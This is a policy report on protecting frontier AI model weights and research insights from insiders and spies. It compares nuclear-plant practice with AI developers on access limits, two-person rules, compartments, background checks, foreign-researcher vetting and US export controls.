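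Visiting evaluators, vendors' support staff, new researchers whose checks are still under way and most product engineers could work under some form of digital escort. Administrators of the identity system could not perform their main duties this way, because they could switch the escort off. An escort also does little to protect a training recipe that a researcher has to read, because the researcher can remember it afterward.

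Even where these limits work, they hinder debugging and interpretability research, which studies how a model works internally. Popular software for both gives the user full access to the weights, which would break RAND's rules at SL3. The forum post *Implications of the AI security gap* warns that interpretability could suffer especially badly if researchers cannot export large amounts of data from their experiments. Some of that research is meant to make models safer, so a developer would want to provide enough isolated rooms for it.

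### Why copying changes the problem

If someone steals a fuel assembly from a nuclear plant, the next count will be one short. Loose material is harder to track because a small loss can fall within measurement error, but the material is still missing and a better measurement could reveal the loss.

Copying a file of model weights leaves the original in place, so there is no inventory shortfall to reveal the theft. The only trace may be a log entry showing that someone read the file, or an unusual amount of data leaving the network. If the thief had permission to read the file, the log entry will look routine.

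Even if police seize the thief's laptop, they cannot be sure it held the only copy of the stolen model. RAND counted at least one case by 2024, and arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its time leaked irreversibly.

A nuclear plant can rely partly on catching a thief on the way out, because a theft that guards interrupt at the gate has done no lasting harm. At an AI developer, identifying the thief a month later may deter others, but it does not recover the model. The developer should therefore put more of its effort into controlling who can open the file, who else has to agree, and how fast data can leave. A cap on output is especially useful because, like the plant's gate, it allows a theft to be caught in progress. It stretches a theft that would have taken an afternoon over years, which gives the security team time to notice.

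### An illustrative calculation

The chance of having a malicious insider grows with the number of people who have access. Suppose, for illustration, that each of *n* people with access independently has a chance *p* of 1 in 10,000 of becoming a malicious insider in a given year. The chance that at least one of them does so that year is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

| Measure | People with access | Yearly chance for each person | Yearly chance of at least one malicious insider |
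|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 39% |
| Vetting that removes half of the malicious insiders | 5,000 | 1 in 20,000 | 22% |
| Cutting access | 200 | 1 in 10,000 | 2% |
| Vetting and cutting access | 200 | 1 in 20,000 | 1% |

The 1 in 10,000 figure is invented, and the true rate could be much higher or lower. The comparison between the measures is more reliable. Cutting access from 5,000 people to 200 removes 96 percent of the people who could betray the company in this way. Vetting would have to catch 96 percent of malicious insiders to do as well, and it would also turn away some honest people.

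The remaining 200 people could become more attractive targets, because a foreign intelligence service that knew only they could reach the weights would concentrate on them. But even if this made each of them ten times as likely to turn, the yearly chance that at least one of them would turn would be 18 percent, still below the 22 percent for 5,000 people with vetting alone.

The risk also accumulates over the years, because a single theft is enough to lose the weights. Over ten years, a 2 percent yearly chance of theft becomes 18 percent, and a 39 percent yearly chance becomes more than 99 percent. So 200 people with unsupervised access to weights may still be too many. Some of the experts RAND interviewed insisted that weights could not be secure unless the number fell much further, for example to the low tens. Others thought such a cut was unnecessary or impractical. RAND argues that better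 interfaces can ease this conflict, since a researcher who can do the work through a restricted interface does not need unsupervised access.

A short list also makes thorough vetting more affordable. At SL3, RAND recommends extensive screening every six months for employees with access to weights or other sensitive systems. A developer would need 400 screenings a year if 200 employees had that access, and 10,000 if 5,000 did.

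### The two-person rule and temporary access

If none of the 200 can take the weights without a second person's help, then on the same assumptions, the chance that at least two of them are malicious in the same year is about 0.02 percent, or 1 in 5,000. This is a hundredth of the chance that one is. The chance of a successful theft would be lower still, because the two might never discover each other.

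The figure depends heavily on the assumption that insiders become malicious independently of one another. Under that assumption, in a year with one malicious insider, there is only about a 1 percent chance of a second. But colleagues eat lunch together, share opinions about the company and do each other favors, and a malicious insider can use these ties to recruit one of them. If the chance of finding a partner were 10 percent instead of 1 percent, the yearly risk would rise to 0.2 percent.

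An outside recruiter can also break the assumption by approaching both people. RAND points out that recruiters need not reveal who they work for and can invent a cause to suit the target. A recruiter might tell someone who thinks the company is too secretive that the files are for a transparency campaign. If two friends hold that view, the same story could work on both. A recruiter may also start with a small favor and then threaten to expose it.

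A loyal second person may still approve a harmful request because they trust the colleague who made it, or because they have approved fifty like it that week. A developer could reduce this risk by having the system choose the approver from another team, so that the person making the request cannot pick a friend. The approver would still need time to read each request and enough technical knowledge to recognize an odd one.

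For weights, the rule applies most naturally to copying. If a developer opens a new data center and needs a copy of a model there, RAND's SL3 benchmark requires several people to approve that specific transfer, including a senior executive such as the chief information security officer. They also fix the number of copies in advance. The system records the transfer, and each new copy stays under the same access controls as the original.

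The rule also has to cover the software that guards the weights, or a thief could change the software instead of asking for a copy. RAND requires at least two people to approve any update to sensitive code and warns against any way around this, such as a command that forces a change through. At SL4 it adds a waiting period of at least 24 hours, because an attacker who has broken into two employees' computers could otherwise propose a change from one and approve it from the other overnight. At SL5, nobody may interact with the system that holds the weights unless another authorized person is present.

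In many companies, people accumulate permissions as they move between projects, which temporary access is meant to prevent. At SL3, RAND would make all access expire unless someone renewed it. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues describe a stricter form at ISL3 for administrators of systems that hold insights. An administrator requests access for a stated task and loses it automatically after a limited time, and the system records everything done in between.

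This resembles the plant's 31-day review of who may enter each vital area, except that a computer can withdraw permission within hours, without waiting for a manager. It is most effective against outsiders who steal an employee's account, because on most days the account has no access to anything important. It is less effective against a malicious insider, who can wait for a genuine task that requires access or invent one. The log then links the theft to the insider's name and stated reason, which may deter some people but does not replace a second person's approval.

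*Closing the AI Security Gap* rates frontier developers at roughly SL3 overall. If that is right, many of these controls should already be in place, though a general rating is weak evidence that any particular company limits copying to 20 people.

### Why insights need compartments

A computer can hold a file transfer until a second person approves it, but it can't stop someone from discussing sensitive information over lunch. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues include a two-person requirement for the most sensitive insights at ISL4, which would stop a researcher from opening the documents alone. However, the second person can't control what the researcher remembers or repeats afterward.

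The developer therefore has to limit what each person learns. It can do this by dividing information into compartments, each open only to named people who need it for their work. One compartment might cover new model designs and another the methods for cleaning training data. A developer might also separate existing techniques from plans for future research.

To show how compartments would work, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues imagine a company whose training team has found a recipe that greatly reduces the computing power a model needs. Dr. Chen, who works on another team, is deciding which data to collect next. She needs to know how the recipe's efficiency changes with the mix of data. With no compartments and poor security habits, a colleague pastes the whole recipe into a chat channel that dozens of employees can read, and she downloads it to her laptop. The same request goes differently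 at each security level:

| Level | How the company separates insights | What happens to Dr. Chen's request |
|---|---|---|
| ISL1 | It has no compartments, but secures its accounts and devices | She opens the training team's repository and reads the full recipe |
| ISL2 | Managers share sensitive work only with those who need it | Her manager asks the training team's leader, who sends a summary |
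| ISL3 | Compartments have codewords and lists of members, and software enforces the boundaries | A member of the training compartment writes a summary that omits the methods; the system logs the transfer and raises an alert because it is the first of its kind |
| ISL4 | Each compartment has its own encryption keys | Two members must approve the summary, and her copy carries a hidden marker that identifies her as the recipient |
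| ISL5 | The most sensitive compartments have separate buildings and separate staff | Two researchers write the summary and a security officer reviews it; two people then hand it over on removable media |

At ISL5, Dr. Chen does not know who works in the training compartment. Her request goes through administrators, who can see that she made it but not its technical content. Researchers in the most sensitive compartments belong to only one at a time. Moving to another requires a formal review and sometimes a cooling-off period.

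Compartments limit how much a malicious insider can hand over, but they do not make a betrayal less likely. If a developer divides its 200 people into ten compartments of 20, the chance of a malicious insider somewhere among them is still 2 percent a year in the illustrative calculation, or about 0.2 percent for any one compartment. The insider can hand over only one compartment's methods, not all ten. A foreign intelligence service that wanted everything would have to recruit someone in each compartment.

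That benefit disappears if too many people can learn about work across compartments. An executive who receives detailed briefings from all ten compartments is as valuable to a spy as the old shared repository was. The same is true of an administrator who can read every compartment's files, which is one reason for separate encryption keys at ISL4. An AI coding assistant with broad access could also reveal one compartment's work to another.

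### Can researchers work this way?

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues acknowledge that confining people to one compartment is particularly hard to reconcile with AI research, because researchers often make progress by combining ideas from different projects. According to *Implications of the AI security gap*, researchers confined this way would have fewer colleagues to discuss ideas with and would see fewer results from other teams that might have helped their own work.

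One reply is that a company could organize the work so that few people need secrets from two compartments. It could put researchers who regularly depend on each other's results in the same compartment, even if they belong to different teams. Each compartment would be larger, and a leak from it more damaging, but researchers would not have to work across a boundary every day.

Summaries are another answer, and they work best in cases like Dr. Chen's, where she knew what to ask and the answer did not require the recipe. But researchers can't request a summary of a result they don't know exists, so they may miss an unexpected connection between two projects that they would otherwise have noticed. Summaries also take time to write, and the writer may not realize which detail matters to the reader.

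The developer can also reserve the strictest rules for a few insights. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues require exclusive staffing only for the top compartments at ISL5. At ISL3, a person can be on several lists if their work justifies it, and the system monitors for anyone who gathers material from many compartments at once. Some insights lose their value within weeks because competitors discover them independently or something better replaces them. Keeping a compartment after that slows research without protecting anything, so each one should have a date for deciding whether to keep it.

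The objection is therefore strongest against ISL5 and weak against ISL2, where managers only stop sharing sensitive work with people who have no use for it. Most research would probably fit within ISL3's named lists, with one or two senior researchers on several lists so that someone can notice connections. Confining people to a single compartment makes more sense for a finished training recipe, which a small team can apply without knowing what everyone else is working on.

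## Can an AI company investigate applicants as a nuclear plant does?

A developer that keeps lists of who may access its weights and compartments has to decide whom to include. A nuclear plant makes that decision after investigating a person's identity, employment, credit, references and criminal history. An American AI developer can legally do much of the same with the applicant's consent, even in California, where OpenAI and Anthropic have their headquarters. The main exception is criminal history, because a developer can't obtain FBI records as a plant can and has to rely on court records and commercial databases.

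California also waives several of its limits on background checks when another law requires the check. This helps a nuclear plant but not an AI developer that runs checks voluntarily.

### What a private employer may check

The federal Fair Credit Reporting Act governs the reports that employers buy from background-check companies, whether or not they involve credit. The employer must tell the applicant in a separate document that it plans to obtain a report, and must get written permission. An employer inclined to reject the applicant because of the report must first send them a copy and a summary of their rights. The act doesn't cover checks that employers carry out themselves, but California requires employers who collect public records to give the applicant a copy unless the applicant has waived the right to one.

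Every employer in the United States must examine a new hire's documents to confirm their identity and right to work. The new hire chooses which of the acceptable documents to show. Employers can also use E-Verify, a federal service that compares a person's details with government records, but in California they generally have to make a job offer first.

An AI developer can check employment history as a nuclear plant does, with little legal difficulty, by contacting past employers and asking what the applicant did between jobs. But many companies confirm only dates and job titles for fear of lawsuits. An AI researcher's last employer may also be a competitor with its own reasons for praising or criticizing someone who left. AI developers also have no equivalent of the pooled records of access decisions that nuclear licensees use.

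California bars most employers from using credit reports in hiring. One exception covers managers, and another covers jobs with access to trade secrets that the company makes reasonable efforts to keep secret. The trade secret exception would probably cover people who handle weights or training recipes. A developer might find it harder to justify credit checks on everyone who can search a shared repository, since sharing material that widely weakens the claim that it is secret. The developer must also tell each applicant in writing which exception it is using. Several other states restrict these checks, with different exceptions.

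A developer can call references and ask about an applicant's honesty and reliability. If it pays an outside firm to interview friends or neighbors about the applicant's character, federal law requires an additional notice, and the applicant can ask what the investigation will cover.

The rules on criminal history are the strictest. The reviewing official at a nuclear plant evaluates the entire record, but California employers with at least five workers may not ask about convictions until they have made a conditional offer. Before refusing someone because of a conviction, they must consider how serious the offense was, how long ago it happened and how it relates to the job, and give the applicant at least five business days to respond. They may not consider an arrest that did not lead to a conviction, unless the case is still pending. Background-check companies generally may not report convictions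 more than seven years old.

Commercial searches are also less reliable because they mainly match names. In 2021, a California appeals court ruled that the public may not search the courts' electronic criminal records by date of birth or driver's license number. An investigator who finds a conviction under a common name may struggle to tell whether it belongs to the applicant.

### The nuclear route to FBI records

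Nuclear employers get FBI records through section 149 of the Atomic Energy Act (*Fingerprinting for criminal history record checks* in the U.S. Code). The employer takes a person's fingerprints and pays for the check. The NRC sends the prints to the Attorney General and may give the results to the employer.

This route is open only to companies that hold an NRC license or certificate, have applied for one, or have told the NRC in writing that they intend to apply for its approval. An AI developer that planned to build its own reactor might qualify, but it couldn't use the route to screen its researchers. The U.S. Code limits the checks to people who need unescorted access to a reactor or certain radioactive material, or access to protected information about nuclear security. It also requires the NRC to ensure that employers use the results only to decide on that access.

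The 1986 law covered nuclear power plants, and Congress extended it in 2005 to other facilities and materials that the NRC regulates. A final rule from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (2012) then required the checks at non-power reactors, such as those that universities use for research. A similar extension would not reach AI developers, because the NRC has no authority over AI models.

No other federal law appears to give AI developers general access to FBI records. Congress has made separate arrangements for some fields, including banking and child care. A state could pass a law, subject to federal approval, requiring FBI fingerprint checks for certain AI jobs, but the results would go to a government agency, not the company. California makes it a misdemeanor for a developer to ask applicants to request their own state criminal records and hand over a copy.

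A developer's lack of access to FBI records matters less than it might seem, because spies often choose people with clean records. FBI records would mainly help the developer avoid mistaken matches and find convictions in counties it didn't think to search.

### Remote workers with false identities

Taking a job under someone else's name is easier for a remote engineer, who may never meet anyone from the company in person, than for a nuclear welder, who has to come to the plant.

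*AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) describes North Korean operatives who have obtained American technology jobs using stolen identities and AI-generated images. Some rely on "laptop farms", where an accomplice in the United States keeps company computers running so that a worker abroad can control them.

KnowBe4, an American company that teaches employees to recognize online fraud, hired one of these workers in 2024. The applicant passed four video interviews. The background check found nothing wrong because the identity belonged to a real American. KnowBe4 discovered the problem when the new employee's computer started loading malware.

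An applicant using a stolen identity can pass several parts of a nuclear-style investigation. The Social Security number is valid, the credit history is real, and any criminal record is the victim's. The references may be accomplices. Fingerprints can expose the impostor if the FBI already has prints for either person. If it has neither set, the impostor looks like an honest applicant with no record.

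A better defense is to check that the person interviewed, the person identified in the documents, and the person who receives the computer are the same. A developer could require new hires to bring original documents to an office, have someone who interviewed them confirm that the same person has arrived, and hand over the laptop there. This costs little more than a plane ticket and would stop an impostor who can't enter the country.

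An identity check would not stop an accomplice who uses their own name. In 2025, a Maryland man pleaded guilty to a fraud in which he obtained jobs with at least 13 American companies and let someone in China do the work. One of the jobs involved software for the Federal Aviation Administration. He was a US citizen with genuine documents, so even a perfect check would have cleared him. A company could catch this arrangement only by checking, after hiring him, who was doing the work.

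Identity checks also can't reveal whom a person is working for. The Google engineer and the former Twitter employee both used their own names.

### Three ways to investigate more deeply

A developer that wants to learn more about applicants than an ordinary background check reveals has three broad options. The delays and costs below are rough estimates, especially for the second option, which does not yet exist for AI developers.

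| Option | Authority | Depth | Likely delay | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stronger commercial checks | The applicant's consent, within federal and state employment law | Identity in person, past jobs, degrees, court records, references, and credit where state law allows | Days to a few weeks | Low; the company pays |
| Government check of selected matters, without a clearance | Probably a new law or formal program | Government records on chosen concerns, such as links to foreign intelligence | Perhaps weeks if it relies on databases; longer if it includes interviews | Moderate; who would pay is undecided |
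| Full facility and personnel clearances | Existing law, for companies and people who need classified information and have a government sponsor | Finances, foreign contacts, travel, drug use, mental health treatment and conduct, with interviews | Months | High; the government usually pays for the investigation, and the company for security staff, premises and compliance |

The first option is available now. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues include screening of new hires starting at ISL3, the level meant to stop insiders and criminal gangs, and a developer could meet that with good commercial checks. It could pay for searches in every county where an applicant has lived and speak to former colleagues whom the applicant did not choose. It could also ask about outside companies. Once the Google engineer had one, he would have had to disclose it or lie. Private screening can also cover some foreign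 ties. Just Security's *Vetting Foreign AI Talent* points to an export-control rule that lets companies screen employees for "substantive contacts" with certain countries.

Gekker and colleagues argue that commercial checks cannot identify people who are financially vulnerable to blackmail, have troubling contacts with foreign intelligence or could be coerced. They are right that a private investigator has little means of finding foreign contacts an applicant hides, but they overstate the difficulty of identifying financial problems, because California allows credit checks for many of the jobs that matter most here.

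The second option would fill the gap on foreign intelligence. With the applicant's consent, the developer would send the applicant's name to the government, which would search records that no private company can see. Mitch, Malone and colleagues (2025), in *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI*, suggest widening AI developers' access to government vetting programs as one form of voluntary cooperation. Gekker and colleagues cite this work for the idea of using selected parts of the clearance process without issuing a clearance.

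The federal government's vetting of people for "public trust" positions is a partial precedent. Misconduct in these positions could harm the government's operations or public confidence, but the work involves no classified information. Walsh, Beaghley and colleagues explain in *The Personnel Vetting Process* that these people work for the government or on its behalf. Most AI researchers do neither, so a new program would have to extend this vetting to private work.

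A search of government records can find only what the government already knows. It might identify an applicant who has met a known intelligence officer, but not one whom a foreign service will first approach next year. The search is still worth running on the small group with access to model weights or encryption keys, because even a rare match in that group would matter and few people would have to be checked.

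The third option, a security clearance, involves the deepest investigation and is the hardest to obtain. People cannot apply for a clearance themselves. According to Walsh and colleagues, a government agency or a cleared contractor must sponsor them, and they must need classified information for their official duties. A facility clearance, the equivalent for a company, also requires a sponsor and includes a review of foreign ownership. Model weights, however valuable, are not generally classified. A developer can therefore seek clearances for staff on a classified government project, but not simply to learn more about its training team.

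This complicates ISL5, for which Brass-Gershovich and colleagues call for clearances or an equivalent check. A developer with no classified work would need a change in the law or would have to persuade the government to create an equivalent check. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues advise companies that may need ISL5 to start planning early with national security agencies, because building a supply of cleared staff takes sustained investment.

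### Eight months is a long time to wait

The Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency conducts more than 95 percent of federal background investigations. In early 2025, the fastest 90 percent of its initial top secret cases took roughly eight months from start to finish. That time varies with the agency's backlog, and lower clearances take less time.

Technology companies usually hire within weeks. A researcher with offers from two AI developers is unlikely to wait most of a year for one of them, and a technique may lose its value before the person hired to work on it has access to it.

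Suppose a developer has 200 people on its access list and has to replace a fifth of them, or 40 people, every year. If each replacement waits eight months for a clearance, about 27 will be waiting at any given time. With a three-week check, only two or three would be.

Some agencies shorten the wait with an interim clearance. After the applicant submits a detailed questionnaire, the agency checks their identity, citizenship and credit, and searches federal financial and law enforcement databases. It may then allow limited access while the full investigation continues, and can withdraw that access at any time. A developer could similarly start new hires under a digital escort, unless they need to read a secret training recipe.

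### How government checks ranked tenth

*AI Security Priorities* presents adapted government checks as the tenth most cost-effective way to improve AI security. The ranking began with five interviews, which helped the researchers draw up a list of 60 possible projects. Fourteen experts from industry, government and civil society then met at a workshop, added ideas and rated each project's importance from 1 to 5. Seven other experts estimated the effort each would take, including difficulties of coordination as well as money. The researchers counted existing work on each project and combined the results:

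cost-effectiveness = average importance ÷ (average effort × (existing efforts + 1))

The last term lowers the score of projects that many groups are already pursuing. It could not include work that isn't public, so the formula may give too high a score to projects that companies or agencies are pursuing in private.

Before averaging, the researchers converted the importance ratings of 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 to −10, 0, 1, 10 and 100. One rating of 5 therefore counts as much as ten ratings of 4. Government background checks averaged 24.2 on the new scale, so between about 16 and 31 percent of the experts who rated them must have given them a 5. With so few experts, one changed rating could have moved the project several places in the ranking.

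The checks ranked eleventh for cost-effectiveness, with a score of 0.48. The published table lists them tenth because it omits a higher-scoring project on security audits, which the paper already covers among its ten most important projects. They are not among those ten. Experts disagreed about the checks more than usual, with a standard deviation of 1.13 on the original five-point scale, compared with an average of 0.89 across all projects.

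The ranking suggests that some well-informed people think the idea deserves work. The experts did not test whether government checks would catch more insiders than good commercial ones, so the ranking is little evidence on that question.

Gekker and colleagues propose adapting facility and personnel clearances for private AI developers, with several levels of vetting that determine which systems and weights a person can reach. Companies would employ trained facility security officers and repeat checks after hiring. Government agencies would share warnings about how foreign states approach AI staff. New laws would settle which companies must comply and protect any trade secrets they disclose. Gekker and colleagues also warn that overly restrictive vetting can slow research and put off talented applicants.

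It supports the proposal partly with the Google case, which is weak evidence for investigating applicants more deeply before hiring. The North Korean cases are stronger evidence, although much of the remedy in those cases is to meet the applicant in person.

Several of the researchers have commercial interests in AI security. Three work for Irregular, which sells security testing and audits to AI developers and governments, and two of them co-founded the company and hold equity in it. A fourth co-founded Watertight AI, which makes tools for monitoring AI agents. Irregular's staff also helped design the study. RAND asked its peer reviewers to look for bias arising from these interests. The disclosure lists recommendations that could bring these companies business, such as audits and standards, but government background checks are not among them, so there is less reason to suspect bias in that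 proposal than in the ones on auditing.

### Who decides, and how can an applicant reply?

Someone has to evaluate the file that an investigation produces. The reviewing official does this at a nuclear plant, while a trained adjudicator at the hiring or sponsoring agency does it for a security clearance.

The adjudicator has more guidance than the plant's official. *Security Clearance Guidelines in Brief*, by Walsh, Beaghley and colleagues, explains the government's 13 guidelines, which cover topics including foreign influence, personal conduct, finances, drug use and the handling of protected information. Each guideline describes what can raise a concern and what can ease it. For example, unpaid debts count against an applicant, but they count less if they came from a medical emergency and the applicant is repaying them.

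Adjudicators also consider how serious the conduct was, how long ago it happened, whether it was voluntary and whether it is likely to recur. They look at the whole person, and no single issue automatically disqualifies an applicant. They must resolve any remaining doubt in favor of national security, so an applicant can be denied access even if no one has shown that they did anything wrong.

An AI developer could borrow this structure but change the contents. An applicant who took confidential files from a previous employer should worry it more than one who was in debt ten years ago. Written criteria would also help officials reach the same decision in similar cases, which section 73.56 does little to ensure.

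Someone who is refused a clearance may be able to appeal. Walsh and colleagues describe common standards, but appeal procedures differ between agencies. Employees of defense contractors can usually answer a written statement of reasons and ask for a hearing before an administrative judge. Courts rarely reconsider the merits of a refusal, following the Supreme Court's 1988 decision in *Department of the Navy v. Egan*.

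Nuclear workers have more specific protections when a plant uses their FBI records. The plant may not base a final decision solely on an arrest that ended in dismissal or acquittal, or on an arrest more than a year old whose outcome is unknown. The worker can correct, complete and explain the record before a final refusal. The NRC's rule in the eCFR also requires the plant to tell workers how it will use their fingerprints and how they can revise the record. Any worker who is refused access can also request an internal review.

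An applicant refused by an AI developer has much less recourse than one refused by a nuclear plant. They can dispute an error in a purchased background report, and in California they can respond before a company rejects them over a conviction. If the refusal is based on a phone call to a former manager or an investigator's impression, the company usually doesn't have to explain it.

A company that copied a nuclear plant's investigation of applicants but not its appeal process would lack a way to find its mistakes. Suppose 1 in 10,000 applicants is malicious, and a check flags half of the malicious applicants and 2 percent of the honest ones. Among 10,000 applicants, it would flag about 200 honest people and have an even chance of flagging the malicious one. If malicious applicants were a hundred times more common, it would flag 50 of them and still flag 198 honest people. These rates are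 invented, but as long as malicious applicants are rare, most of the people a check flags will be innocent.

Without an appeal, the company would never learn which refusals were wrong, because rejected applicants go elsewhere. It couldn't tell whether one official was harsher than another or whether a database kept confusing people with similar names. A manager could also use a vague security concern to block someone for another reason, such as their criticism of the company.

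The appeal can be simple. A developer could give the applicant written reasons and the relevant parts of the file, allow a week or two for a reply, and have someone outside the security team review the decision, with the power to reverse it. Including a reviewer from outside the company would make the appeal more independent than one at a nuclear plant.

Government checks make an appeal harder to provide. If an agency reports a possible link to foreign intelligence, it may refuse to tell the company why, in which case the company can't give the applicant a reason. Any program that uses these checks would need a cleared reviewer who can see the evidence and give the applicant at least an unclassified summary. Gekker and colleagues don't include an appeal for people who are refused in their list of elements for a successful program.

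Applicants would have a greater need for a way to appeal if AI developers began to share their refusals, as nuclear licensees do, because a mistake at one company could then keep a researcher out of the whole industry. A shared database would probably come under the Fair Credit Reporting Act, which would let researchers see their entries and dispute errors, but not challenge a company's judgment of facts that were correct.

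## How should foreign researchers be vetted?

American background checks reveal most about people who have spent their lives in America. A search of county courts won't cover the years a researcher spent in Shanghai or Riyadh, and the FBI's fingerprint records contain few foreign convictions. An AI developer therefore has less information when it vets someone from abroad, and it may have to vet many such people.

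### How many researchers come from abroad?

AI developers don't publish the nationalities of their staff, so the best figures describe the wider field. According to Just Security, the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a research group at Georgetown University, found that about 70 percent of leading AI researchers in the United States were foreign-born or foreign-educated as of July 2023. That figure includes immigrants who have become US citizens and Americans who earned a degree abroad.

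The figure usually cited for researchers trained in China is 38 percent, from the think tank MacroPolo, but sources differ on what it measures. Just Security describes it as the share of researchers publishing at NeurIPS 2024 and other leading AI conferences who earned their first degree in China. Antena 3's *„China deja are spioni” în laboratoarele de AI ale SUA*, which relays a South China Morning Post report, describes it as the share of top AI researchers working in the United States who come from China, slightly more than the 37 percent who are American.

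The second account matches MacroPolo's 2024 edition, which used papers from the 2022 NeurIPS conference and assigned researchers to the country of their first degree. If so, the figure is about four years old. It includes university researchers and people who may since have become Americans, so it can't support Antena 3's statement that almost 40 percent of employees at American AI developers are Chinese. It does suggest that a developer that refused to hire Chinese researchers would lose much of the talent available to it.

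### Citizenship in the nuclear rules

A nuclear power plant can give a badge to a foreign welder. The plant has to confirm the welder's identity and immigration status, but section 73.56 does not require citizenship. The Department of Energy's program for weapons work effectively requires citizenship, because workers need a clearance and agencies generally clear only citizens. An agency can give a noncitizen with rare expertise limited access to some classified information, but it seldom does.

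Nuclear export law also gives plants a reason to vet foreign staff. The Department of Energy's Part 810 rules restrict the sharing of reactor technology with nationals of many countries, even if they work in the United States. A general authorization lets plants share this technology with foreign employees who have unescorted access under the NRC's standards and have signed a confidentiality agreement, as long as the employer reports the transfer. AI developers have no comparable rule.

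RAND's ISL5 follows the weapons model. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues would share certain insights only with people cleared under a single country's system, "e.g., cleared U.S. persons", and would rule out routine sharing with foreign-national staff. Gekker and colleagues propose adapted clearances, which could follow either model depending on whether they keep the citizenship requirement.

Just Security's proposal is closer to the power-plant model. A researcher's nationality would affect which export rules apply, but most decisions would depend on their contacts, their conduct and the access they need. Jacob Coxon, a former researcher at OpenAI and Anthropic, favors mandatory background checks and possibly hiring limits like those in aerospace, according to NDTV's *China Already Has Spies At Anthropic And OpenAI*.

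In April 2026, Katrina Mulligan of OpenAI's national security team called instead for an "accelerated pathway to citizenship" for foreign hires (Dwoskin, Duncan and colleagues, 2026, *An FBI arrest revives fears that U.S. tech companies are hiring spies*). This would make more researchers eligible for clearances, though citizenship alone would not make them harder to bribe or threaten.

### When access counts as an export

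If a company releases controlled technology or source code to a foreign person in the United States, US law treats the release as an export to that person's home country. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) enforces this deemed-export rule. Showing someone a document can count as a release, and so can explaining its contents aloud. European Union export law has no general equivalent for conversations inside the EU.

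Under the deemed-export rule, "foreign person" excludes green-card holders, refugees and people with asylum. According to Dwoskin and colleagues, the OpenAI engineer charged over the recording device had a green card and had lived in the United States for more than a decade. The rule therefore would not have restricted his access.

The relevant country can also depend on which agency's rules apply. BIS looks at a person's most recent citizenship or permanent residence. The State Department, which administers the International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR) for military technology, also considers former citizenships. If a researcher gave up Chinese citizenship to become Canadian, BIS would treat them as Canadian, but the State Department would still consider their former Chinese citizenship under ITAR.

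The export list no longer has an entry for model weights. In January 2025, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) added one for the unreleased weights of certain advanced models trained with more than 10²⁶ computational operations. It required a license worldwide, with a presumption of denial (Trade Compliance Resource Hub, 2025). BIS announced that May that it would not enforce the framework. A rule that took effect on November 19, 2026 removed the entry, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). A related rule that extended the control to some weights produced abroad was also removed, according to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026).

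The list has no general entry for AI training methods either, so an engineer in San Francisco can ordinarily explain one of these methods to a Chinese colleague without a license. The developer must still observe broader restrictions, such as those on helping foreign military intelligence.

Export law may control a model's answers even though the model itself is not on any export control list. For example, a foreign researcher who tests an unreleased model for knowledge of biological weapons or hacking may receive controlled information. According to Just Security, this risk is greatest for staff who work with powerful unreleased models, because these usually have fewer restrictions than the public versions.

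The government can also impose a control by letter, as it did to Anthropic on June 12, 2026. Commerce told the company that it needed a license to give any foreign person access to its newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Fortune (2026) reported that the order covered Anthropic's noncitizen employees in the United States. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) quoted an official as saying that the administration had first tried and failed to get Anthropic to pause the release. Anthropic could not quickly separate users by nationality, so it disabled both models for everyone.

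Two weeks later, a second letter exempted Anthropic's foreign employees from the license requirement for Mythos 5 but did not mention Fable 5, according to Mondaq's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls To Advanced AI Models*. Commerce lifted the controls on June 30. The National Law Review's *Choosing Between U.S. and Chinese AI Models* notes that nothing about the episode appeared in the Federal Register, where agencies normally publish their rules.

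The letter rested on a new reading of the law. In opinions published in 2009, 2011 and 2014, BIS had advised companies that using software over the internet was not an export if the user received no technology or source code. A bill in Congress would give BIS power over remote access, which suggests that some legislators think it lacks that power now. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued, partly on the ground that Commerce had exceeded its authority.

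If the government's interpretation stands, a developer would have to know which of its internal tools use a controlled model. The law firm Greenberg Traurig warns that a deemed export could occur when a foreign employee uses such a model indirectly, or when a company system automatically sends the employee's request to it. For example, a foreign engineer who asked a coding assistant to fix a bug could cause a deemed export without knowing which model the assistant used.

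### What a technology control plan contains

Companies in aerospace and chipmaking have employed foreign engineers under the deemed-export rule for decades. They use technology control plans, which are written procedures for who may see controlled technology and under what conditions. BIS looks for six elements: commitment from management, physical security, information security, personnel screening, training and self-evaluation. Just Security proposes that every AI developer whose foreign staff might reach controlled information adopt such a plan, with vetting that depends on access:

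| What the employee can do | Proposed vetting |
|---|---|
| Ordinary work | Immigration status and a search of government lists of restricted people |
| Query unreleased models, or test them for weapons or hacking knowledge | A review of the person's contacts with certain countries |
| Move raw weights or disable a model's safeguards | A detailed questionnaire, criteria adapted from the clearance guidelines, and continuous vetting |

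The middle level uses ITAR's concept of "substantive contacts", which include regular travel to the countries of concern, continuing contact with their agents or nationals, and business or financial ties. Under ITAR, nationality alone does not bar access, but substantive contacts raise a presumption of risk that technology will be diverted.

Applied literally, this test would flag almost any Chinese researcher who calls their parents, because the parents are Chinese nationals. A developer would have to distinguish a weekly call to a parent from a paid advisory role at a state laboratory. If it disqualified researchers for either, it would still be excluding people by nationality.

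Suppose a Chinese researcher on a work visa joins a team that improves a model's reasoning. Under the plan, she could use the internal model for her ordinary work. The system would log her requests and the model's answers, because the model can generate controlled information that no stored file contains. If her job required controlled technology, the developer would apply for a license in her name, submit her resume for a review of diversion risk, and keep her away from that work until the Bureau of Industry and Security decided.

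The State Department's policy is to deny ITAR licenses for Chinese nationals, and a developer can't always predict whether a model's answer will contain military technical data. Just Security would therefore exclude Chinese nationals from tests designed to draw out weapons information, but not from using the model in general.

California law complicates vetting because a developer that buys an investigative report on a candidate must let the candidate request a copy. Tom Lyons of the 2430 Group, an organization that works against economic espionage, told the Senate Judiciary Committee that this requirement can prevent companies from checking for foreign influence, because they should not show a counterintelligence assessment to its subject.

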